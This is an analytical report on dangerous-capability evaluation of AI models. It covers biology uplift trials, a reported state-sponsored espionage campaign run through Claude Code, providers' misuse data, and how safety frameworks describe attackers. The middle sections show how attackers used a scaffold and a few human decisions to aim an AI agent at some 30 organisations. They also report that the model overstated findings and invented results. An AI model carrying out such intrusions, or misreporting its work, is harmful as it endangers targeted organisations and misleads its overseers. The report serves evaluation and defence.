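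Experts could pose a high risk even if their uplift from AI is low. For example, a skilled team might complete 60% of a project's steps without AI and 80% with it, while novices go from 5% to 17%. The novices' completion rate more than triples, but the experts are far closer to finishing. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the Active Site trial, calls for new study designs to measure expert uplift and warns that they will be much harder to carry out.

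### Later models and more practised users

Novice results also go out of date quickly. The review describes an earlier OpenAI study of 100 people, which found that GPT-4 gave at most a slight and statistically insignificant benefit on questions about creating biological threats. Novices using mid-2025 models later showed large gains on written problems. The tasks differed, so better models may not explain the whole change, but anyone relying on the GPT-4 result would have greatly underestimated the later models.

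The laboratory result may have the same problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly worded questions better. GPT-5 was released in the fifth week of the trial, too late to be used for most of the work, and several generations of models have come out since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, on which GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures the models alone, so it doesn't measure how much they would help a novice at the bench.

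Users may also improve with practice. Four hours of training is little preparation for eight weeks of work, and people who use AI every day may learn when to trust it and what to show it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a later study of an unreleased model, with 527 non-expert entries across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The study's organisers tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models, which makes the comparison between groups fairer, but the average result still depends on how experienced the participants are.

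*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative they compared the system with, instead of reporting only "uplift". Like the operational profile for a reliability estimate, these details specify the conditions under which the result was obtained. For example, the Active Site trial measured how mid-2025 models affected inexperienced students' laboratory success, compared with the internet alone.

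GovAI recommends repeating such trials about every six months, and sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. New results could change risk estimates considerably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished all three core tasks, fivefold uplift would mean that about a third of novices finished them.

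## A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude

Researchers can recruit students for an eight-week laboratory trial, but they can't recruit a state's hackers. Most public evidence about how well-resourced attackers use AI models comes from the companies that run the models and sometimes catch an attacker using them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered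 hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, its targets fit the interests of Chinese intelligence, and its operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

Most of the intrusions failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successes, and a press report stored by the AI Incident Database puts the number at "as many as four". Four out of 30 would be a success rate of 13%.

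### The division of labour

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the hands-on work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, this took perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

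Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a preliminary estimate that the model, directed by one operator, had done the work of a ten-person team. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

These estimates leave out much of the preparation for the attacks. The group had built a scaffold that split the work among several copies of the model, kept track of progress and connected the model to other software. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the scaffold and that building it was the hardest part of the whole system. The connected tools were mostly open-source programs that legitimate security testers also use, and Anthropic found little custom malware.

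A scaffold costs a lot to build and little to reuse, which favours attacking many targets. If building it takes F hours of human work, and directing each attack takes h hours, then

human hours per target = F/n + h

where n is the number of targets. With invented figures of 600 hours to build the scaffold and 2 hours to direct each attack, one target costs 602 hours, 30 targets cost 22 hours each, and 300 cost 4 hours each.

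Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Operators had to check all its claims, which added work to each attack, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Unlike many of the novices in the biology studies, these operators presumably had enough expertise to judge its answers, and they could test many of the claims directly.

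The group was also patient. The model kept detailed records, so operators could stop and resume an attack over several days. Anthropic found signs that the operators had handed lasting access to other teams for longer operations.

### Doubts about the account

Several security researchers immediately questioned the report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no technical traces that defenders could look for, and that existing products already detect the techniques it describes. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with companies and research labs.

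Others were harsher. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who runs a security company and doubted that attackers could get so much from models that often obstruct or mislead other users. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, so LeCun also had an interest in the question. A column in SC Media noted that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from governments and victims, or with independent analysis.

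The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the reported speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic had used the speed as evidence that the model was working without people. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can easily send that many.

The objections weaken Anthropic's claims about how much the model contributed more than they weaken its description of how the group spent its effort. If standard automation could have done half the work, the uplift from AI was smaller, but the group would still have built a scaffold, pointed it at 30 organisations and kept people in charge of the main decisions. The evidence for that description comes mainly from Anthropic's own records.

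### What Anthropic's tests had measured

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after it detected the campaign. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the model's safety tests, concluded that the model had a "critical gap" in its ability to run mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Expert testers who tried the model had reached the same view.

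The forum post *baybar's Shortform* pointed out that readers of this document would not have expected such a campaign to be possible yet. The mismatch is even larger because the attackers must have used an earlier model, and earlier Claude models had mostly scored lower on the same tests. One reply suggested that Anthropic may already have known about the campaign and decided that it did not count as mostly autonomous.

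Both accounts could be accurate, because the tests and the campaign involved different kinds of effort:

| | Anthropic's simulated networks | The espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Nine networks of 25–50 machines | About 30 real organisations |
| Attempts | Five per network | Many targets in parallel, resumed over several days |
| Human direction | None, since the tests measured autonomous attacks | Four to six decisions per campaign |
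| Software around the model | A command line on a standard security-testing machine | A purpose-built scaffold connected to open-source tools |
| Success | Reaching at least one critical asset on a given network | Useful intelligence from any target |

At least one model reached a critical asset on four of the nine networks. Anthropic based its conclusion on the five where no model did, but an espionage group with 30 targets can accept failure on most of them.

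The number of attempts explains part of the difference. If every target had the same 13% chance of falling to an attack, an evaluator who made five attempts on one target would have a 49% chance of seeing no success, while a group that attacked 30 targets once each would have only about a 1% chance. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the chance of failing all 25 attempts, five on each of five networks, is about 3%. The five networks were probably harder than the average real target, or the simple set-up held the model back.

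There is some evidence for the second explanation. Carnegie Mellon University researchers designed the simulated networks with Anthropic and wrote specialised software to help models attack them. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* reports their earlier finding that almost no popular model could attack a network of several machines on its own. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic left out the specialised software because models had become more capable. This made the test a better measure of the model alone, but it removed the kind of software that the attackers had spent the most human work on and that had made a large difference on InterCode CTF.

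In its tests on separate hacking tasks, Anthropic did give Sonnet 4.5 repeated attempts, which it argued are expensive but better reflect how a motivated attacker behaves. With 30 attempts at each of 37 Cybench challenges, the model solved over 80% of them. On a harder private set of 23 challenges, it solved almost none at expert level. Graham told the House committee that the campaign had involved no fundamentally new techniques, so a lack of expert-level skill may not have hindered it much. Another reply to baybar similarly argued that being unable to do advanced operations offers little safety if simple ones are enough.

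Anthropic had anticipated some of this in the system card, which lists three dangers: serious attacks by unskilled groups, a large increase in minor attacks, and more effective state groups. Anthropic noted that a model might help a state group while doing a smaller share of the attack. A test of autonomous attacks is suited to the danger from unskilled groups, who need the model to do nearly everything, but it reveals much less about a state group that can supply the scaffold and judgment itself.

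### Whether other attackers work this way

Most of the misuse that Anthropic catches is quite different from this campaign. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. About 69% had used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

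The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 on a scale Anthropic devised to measure how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The group had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because of the scaffold that linked its techniques. A list of techniques would therefore have left out the most important part of its effort profile.

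Over the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

By the end of 2025, other companies had mostly seen attackers use AI for routine tasks. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the House committee that until recently government-backed groups had used generative AI mainly for tasks such as troubleshooting, research and writing. Over the previous year, Google had also found malware that called a language model while running, though Hansen described this as "still nascent". According to The Stack, OpenAI described attackers using its models to write basic prototypes typical of low- to mid-quality malware in its October 2025 report.

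The espionage group's methods had spread by the following autumn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports similar methods in every class of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. That is a third of the targets, compared with 13% for the state group, although political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations.

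Some of these attackers downloaded a scaffold published by someone else. In the formula above, this reduces F almost to zero, so a single person can use an approach that in 2025 had required a team to build its own software. Anthropic argues that intent now separates state groups from criminals and activists more than sophistication does. Its own cases give some reason for caution, since people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Anthropic also says it chose notable and novel cases that "aren't typical misuse", so they are evidence that lone attackers sometimes work this way, but not of how many do.

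### What providers cannot see

The 832 banned accounts and the published case studies are both selected samples, and the selection could push an estimate in either direction. Suppose that some attackers make heavy use of a model inside victims' networks, and the rest use it only for preparation. The true ratio of heavy to light users is

true odds = observed odds × (d_light / d_heavy)

where d is the chance that the company catches an account of that kind and includes it in the analysis. In Guru and colleagues' data the observed odds are 54 to 778. If heavy users are four times as likely as light ones to appear in the data, their true share is 1.7%. If they are a quarter as likely, it is 22%.

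Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is closer, and Anthropic may not know either. Heavy use leaves more traces, and the espionage campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. But well-resourced groups also put more effort into hiding. Some attackers now use stolen access to AI services, so their activity appears to come from the legitimate customer, as Anthropic found in several of its 2026 cases. Anthropic detected no malicious hacking on its strongest models in that period and credits their safeguards, but the result would be the same if it had missed some hacking.

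The group's observed effort is a minimum because Anthropic stopped the attacks. Graham told the House committee that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and it banned accounts over the following ten days. Anthropic therefore observed at most about three and a half weeks of confirmed attacks. The group might have spent months on the same targets if it had not been stopped.

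The formula cannot correct for attackers whom a company has no chance of catching, because d is then zero. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. It still considers the campaign probably representative of how attackers use other leading models, but it gives no evidence from those models. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers, as OpenAI assumed an adversary would do with gpt-oss, do not appear in any provider's records.

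Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group had used an American service. She told CyberScoop that she would have expected it to build something in-house, and suspected that the group wanted people to notice. Graham told the House committee that American models were the best available, which forced the group onto a service where Anthropic could catch it. That pressure weakens as open models improve. Given AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, a similar group could have run a model with comparable hacking ability on its own machines by about spring 2026.

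## Which adversaries safety frameworks and EU rules tell evaluators to match

Anthropic could describe the espionage group's effort because it had caught the group. Evaluators testing an unreleased model have no attacker to observe, so they have to imagine one and decide how hard it would try. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks that settle parts of this question in advance, most of them since a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. The frameworks consist mostly of promises that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company will add certain safeguards or, in the extreme case, keep the model private. If evaluators imagine an attacker who tries less hard than real ones would, they may miss some of the model's abilities, and the company would then not have to act on its promise.

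### How hard the companies promise to try

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators aim to approximate the most that the adversary in the company's threat model could get out of a model, which OpenAI describes as "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors." They test the model at its highest settings, in a version that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available. The target depends on the access attackers will have, so if OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should retrain the model, as they did with gpt-oss.

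OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. It accounts for this uncertainty when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, but does not say how large a margin it uses. In August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced it would revise the framework, which dates from April 2025. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability.

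The wording of Microsoft's framework allows evaluators to run a small test and estimate what a bigger effort would achieve. Zhang, who compared the frameworks of twelve developers in April 2026, quotes Microsoft's rule that elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors". This saves money, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve beyond the last result, which the invented evaluators got wrong.

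The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the most practical detail. Meta chooses the adversary based on how it plans to release the model. For a closed model, it assumes people who have access only through an interface and use the best available prompts and jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards). For an open-weight model, or one that customers can fine-tune, it also assumes people who can continue the training. Before releasing weights, Meta trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. When testing agents, evaluators use a scaffold suited to the task and read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix.

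Meta promises a generous token budget, up to the model's maximum context length (the amount of text it can hold at once) or "the point at which performance plateaus". Both limits are weak. Models can work far beyond their context length with compaction (condensing earlier text to free up space), and in AISI's hacking tests scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. A plateau found with one scaffold may also not hold for an attacker using another.

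Meta is also one of the few developers to commit to a number of attempts. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in each category within ten attempts, Meta rates its hacking risk as moderate or lower and does not need to run the harder tests. A model that scores 74% would reach 89% with 100 attempts and 94% with 500 if its success followed the law that Wei and colleagues fitted to their agent, with the same b of 0.40. These are long extrapolations, but they show how much the rating depends on the ten-attempt limit. Meta does not explain why an attacker would stop after ten attempts.

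### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, companies can show they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

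Under the Code's safety and security chapter, evaluators should elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods that at least match what the relevant misuse actors could do. They should also match the tools and scaffolds the model is likely to have in use. This is stricter than a general promise of realism because it sets a minimum. But the relevant misuse actors come from the company's own risk scenarios, so a company that assumes a weaker attacker has a lower minimum to meet.

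OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary of how it meets the Code and its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. It repeats that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, and adds a kind of safety margin. In some cases, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule this out.

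This document is slightly more specific about hacking than the older *Preparedness Framework*. Both set a threshold at a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets. Only this document says who benefits, referring to help for "small organizations", but it does not specify their size or budget.

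### The attackers that companies name

Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the twelve frameworks. The table gives the substance for ten of them:

| Developer and version | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic, version 3.1, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
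| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | From small cells of low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups of high skill | None, but it uses expert teams working for a month or more as a yardstick |
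| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled actors, such as people with a science education, and experts with a PhD | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background, and experts | "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, 2024–2025 | None | None |

Anthropic has since updated its policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

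Most of these descriptions are too vague to design a test from. Zhang asks what makes an actor well-resourced, where low skill ends and medium skill begins, and whether five or a hundred attempts is closer to what an attacker could make. Several of the same companies promise realistic tests, but Zhang argues that a test can only be realistic for a particular actor, so nobody can check the promise until the company describes one.

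Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have the greatest need to describe potential attackers because they can neither monitor nor withdraw a model after release. Yet they have published the least on the subject and have largely not disclosed which attackers they have in mind.

Magic, a small company that builds coding models, gives the most exact description of an adversary. A model reaches the threshold in Magic's policy if an undergraduate-level attacker who uses it and spends three months and $1 million on computing "has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". Evaluators can use these figures to set their own budget and schedule.

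### RAND's tiers and Zhang's six attributes

Security researchers already had a scale for attackers. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft, RAND divided attackers into five tiers:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading state-level hacking institutions
5. top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions.

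RAND describes each tier by its staff, knowledge, equipment, money and time. The second tier, for instance, covers one person skilled in information security who has a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. Magic's attacker has 100 times as much money but possibly less skill, so it does not clearly match any one tier.

Google DeepMind uses these tiers to decide how well to guard a model. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with biological and similar weapons are unlikely to be able to mount a third-tier operation to steal the model. RAND built the scale to rate attackers who try to steal models. Eliciting dangerous help from a model takes different skills, so an attacker's tier may be a poor guide to how well they can elicit such help.

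A single scale also assumes that money, skill and time rise together. The Chalmers researchers had already found that they could not combine students' hours, computing and skill into one number. Zhang keeps them apart, with six attributes that each have four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Magic's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Extends what the field thinks possible | Not stated |
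| Prior knowledge of the subject | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Undergraduate level |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Apparently one person |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Not stated |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Three months |

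Even the most precise attacker description in the survey omits two of the six attributes. The first omission matters a great deal to an evaluator, because an attacker who can retrain a model will spend $1 million very differently from one who can only run it.

Zhang based the money tiers on past attacks. In a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. For hacking, Zhang based the time tiers on the security company Mandiant's figures for how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them. In 2025, about 42% of intrusions went undetected for a week or less, and about 12% for more than six months. These figures leave out preparation and end at detection, so they understate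 the time attackers were willing to spend. Zhang treats them only as rough proxies.

The scheme is most useful for separating attackers that a looser label would group together. Zhang describes a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, with access to a university laboratory, several months and almost no money. Another example is a criminal group of five with more money and AI skill but little knowledge of its targets and only a few days. A company might call both "moderately capable". Zhang would test for the first with planning tasks and participants who know biology, and for the second with repeated sessions in which the model has to supply the missing knowledge.

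The scheme is hard to apply, though, and Zhang's own examples contain slips. The graduate has hardly used AI beyond ordinary chatbots, which fits the lowest tier for technical skill, but Zhang assigns the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang puts them in a tier for people who control their own. If the scheme's designer can misplace an attacker, two companies could easily put the same attacker in different tiers.

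Zhang also suggests that evaluators use jailbreaks to model attackers with little AI skill and retraining to model experts. This probably underestimates beginners, who can download a model that an expert has retrained or a scaffold that someone else has published, as some of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases did. Evaluators modelling beginners should therefore use the best publicly available tools.

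### From an attacker to a test plan

To see how much a description settles, take RAND's second-tier professional, with $10,000 and four weeks, and Magic's attacker, with $1 million and thirteen weeks. Assume that both spend all their money on computing. Half goes on retraining during a period of tuning, and half on attempts at a single target. The number of attempts is then

attempts = (M/2) / c

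where M is the attacker's money and c is the cost of one attempt. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and an attempt with a limit of a billion would cost about $200 at the same rate. Wei and colleagues paid about $4.50 an hour for a processor.

| | RAND's second tier | Magic's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of tuning | 3 | 10 |
| Weeks of attack | 1 | 3 |
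| Processor time for retraining | 1,100 hours | 111,000 hours |
| Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens | 500 | 50,000 |
| Or attempts with a limit of 1 billion tokens | 25 | 2,500 |

The description fixes total spending on attempts, but evaluators can choose between many short attempts and fewer long ones. The common practice of ten attempts at $10 each costs $100 per target, 2% of what even the less wealthy attacker would spend on attempts.

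Matching the attempts of Magic's attacker on a test with 71 hacking tasks, like AISI's, would cost $35.5 million, because each task represents a separate target that would need its own $500,000 of attempts. Matching the other attacker's attempts would cost about $355,000. Evaluators pay for tuning only once, because the same retrained model and scaffold serve every task. They can therefore afford to match a wealthy attacker's tuning, but for attempts they would have to use a few tasks or extrapolate from smaller runs, as Microsoft's rule allows.

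A live system that locks accounts or raises alarms also limits attempts. Against one, Magic's attacker might get only a dozen tries however much money was left, and would do better to spend the rest on tuning. Even so, stating the attacker's money and time narrows the choices a lot, which the term "well-resourced" does not do on its own.

Describing the attacker is also better than stating a number of attempts, because the number goes out of date as computing prices and model skill change. Magic wrote its description in July 2024, and the same $1 million buys a far more capable attack now. A test specified only as "ten attempts" would have stayed the same size while real attackers' options grew.

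### An attacker too strong to match

Some attackers have more resources than any evaluator. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

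The difficulty comes partly from the choice of actor. Evaluators can test whether a model helps novices by recruiting novices and watching them, as the biology trials did. A state programme has its own experts, laboratories and years to work, which a company can't reproduce in the weeks before a release. Good scores on expert-level tests raise the concern that a model could help such a programme, but they don't measure how much.

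The computer scientist David Krueger made the wider point to a Canadian parliamentary committee in the same month, saying that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Meta is more hopeful and designs its first round of tests to "validate the absence of risk". Those tests are meant to be sensitive, so that any sign of danger leads to harder ones. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the first round gives the model at least the help that the attacker would have.

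When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it tends to assume the model has and adds safeguards. This is probably the best available approach to state actors. However, a company that follows it will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and the stronger the attacker it names, the more often this will happen.

### Why the wording stays vague

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. One framework's 75% for matching its elicitation to likely misusers is therefore unusually high.

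SaferAI found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions. A framework combining the companies' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the vagueness is avoidable. But SaferAI scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. For example, OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss described its adversary's skill, computing resources and data in some detail, while OpenAI's safety framework names novices, experts and other actors without specifying their budgets.

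Companies give several reasons for leaving details out. Meta withholds the full steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security, since a complete scenario could serve as instructions. It also prefers to define the adversary by the type of release because it says a fixed list of attack techniques would not keep up with realistic threats. OpenAI redacts some results to protect safety or intellectual property. SaferAI accepts that some discretion may be practical while the science is so uncertain.

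These reasons justify withholding methods, but they are much weaker reasons for not describing the attacker. Stating an attacker's budget and deadline doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack, and Magic published both. A description of who might attack also goes out of date more slowly than the techniques they might use.

Legal and commercial pressures may matter more, although the companies do not cite them as reasons for vagueness. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. A regulator can check a company's promise to match a named attacker much more easily than a promise of appropriate elicitation.

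Competition also gives companies a reason to choose weaker attackers. A company that names a strong one will find harm harder to rule out and will have to add costly safeguards, while a rival that names a weak one, or none, can release sooner. Anthropic faced a similar problem with pausing. The first versions of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because it believed that slowing down alone would let less responsible developers take the lead.

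Zhang proposes that companies fill in all six attributes in their frameworks, and that each model's test report explain how the tests addressed them. An independent auditor would check the frameworks and the reports. A public registry would record each profile before the results were known, because a company that describes its attacker only after seeing the scores can choose one whom the tests happen to cover. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason.

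## When one group's test results can be applied to another

Even if every company registered the attacker it had in mind, its evaluators would seldom work exactly as that attacker would. They would have less time or a different mix of skills. How far they can use their results to estimate what the attacker could do depends on what differs between the two groups.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who tested | Whose use the result had to cover | Main differences | Direction of the error |
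|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 guidance software | Engineers who had used it on Ariane 4 | Ariane 5's flight | The inputs, not the amount of testing | Software looked safer than it was |
| Chalmers network | 13 students over seven weeks | Attackers who want something from a particular target | Total effort, motivation, freedom to work together | Network probably looked safer than it was, though nobody measured this |
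| InterCode CTF | The 2023 team, with a simple prompt and one attempt per task | Later teams | Mix of techniques, number of attempts | Model looked weaker than it was |
| AISI's larger budgets | Evaluators with the usual token caps | Anyone who can pay for more tokens | Total effort | Models looked weaker on hacking, about the same on some other tests |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI's own researchers | Everyone who downloads the weights | Number of people, time, data, training skill | Not yet known, and it may differ from group to group |
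| Biology novices | Evaluators who put written questions directly to the models | Beginners, on paper and in a laboratory | Skill, speed of feedback, what the model gets to see | Models mostly looked more useful to beginners than they were |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic, on simulated networks with no human direction | A state-sponsored group | Scaffold, human direction, number of targets | Model looked less useful to attackers than it was |
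| Safety frameworks | Evaluators matching an attacker chosen in advance | Whoever actually attacks | Money, time, skill, access | Too low if the company names a weak attacker, with more false alarms if it names a strong one |

Most of these results were accurate for the people who obtained them. GPT-4 did solve 40 beginner tasks with a simple prompt, and the guidance software did work on Ariane 4. The errors came from applying the results elsewhere, and they mostly made a system look safer or a model look weaker than it was, as one would expect when the later group tries harder or tries something new. The biology studies are the main exception, because novices often got less out of the models than the evaluators had.

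The eight cases are a poor guide to how often a mismatch matters, because people study a case when something has gone wrong or when a later team has done much better. Some plateaus do hold, but they attract little attention. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model whose success rate on the hacking benchmark Cybench hardly rose when the evaluators simulated much larger token budgets, even though it had regularly run out of tokens. Someone who spent more on that model without improving the method would probably have gained little.

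The cases also need different remedies. AISI's larger budgets changed only the amount of effort, so evaluators could measure the effect by running the same setup for longer. The Ariane engineers needed a single test with the new trajectory. The espionage group differed from Anthropic's evaluators in its software, human direction and number of targets, and no single extra test would have covered all three. If two groups have similar skill and access but divide their effort differently, a standard statistical correction is available.

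### Reweighting by effort

Suppose that evaluators give a share p(x) of their effort to techniques of type x, and that a later group gives it a share q(x). If a week of work on type x produces r(x) new techniques, the later group finds

Σ q(x) · r(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · r(x)

new techniques a week. The right-hand side is the evaluators' own record with each discovery counted q(x)/p(x) times. Testers of ordinary software use the same method, as Zhao notes. They can try failure-prone inputs far more often than users would and then weight the results back to the users' profile, which gives an unbiased estimate if the sampling assumptions hold.

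*Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) gives two conditions for this kind of estimate. Anything that occurs in the target population must also occur in the source population, a condition statisticians call overlap. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must be the same in both. For elicitation, this means the evaluators must have tried every type of technique the later group will use, and a week of retraining must produce the same gain for both groups.

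The hypothetical evaluators who spent 95% of their effort on better prompts and tools (type A) and 5% on retraining and very long runs (type B) meet both conditions. In ten weeks, they can expect to find 7.25 type B techniques with half a week's worth of effort, or 14.5 per week of effort. The second group spends 80% of its time on type B, so it should find 14.5 × 0.8, or 11.6, type B techniques a week. Type A adds about 0.2 a week, judging by the evaluators' last two weeks, for a total of about 11.8. This is slightly above the true rate of 10.6 because the evaluators found some of their type B techniques when more were left to discover.

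This is far better than the single fitted curve, which implied that about two techniques remained. But a count of about seven varies by chance by about its square root, or 37%, so the evaluators could expect anything from 7 to 16 a week. A 95% interval would run from about 4.5 to 23. Reweighting also requires the evaluators to have logged their effort by type, not just the total number of weeks.

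Seven finds also reveal very little about how many type B techniques exist. Each row of this table describes a different supply that would have given the evaluators about the same result:

| Type B techniques in existence | Finds per technique per week of effort | Evaluators' finds in ten weeks | Second group's starting rate per week | Second group's finds in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 13 |
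| 40 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 31 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 58 |
| 160 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 84 |

The starting rates are close, but the ten-week totals differ by a factor of more than six. Reweighting can therefore give a fair idea of the second group's first week while leaving its eventual total almost unknown.

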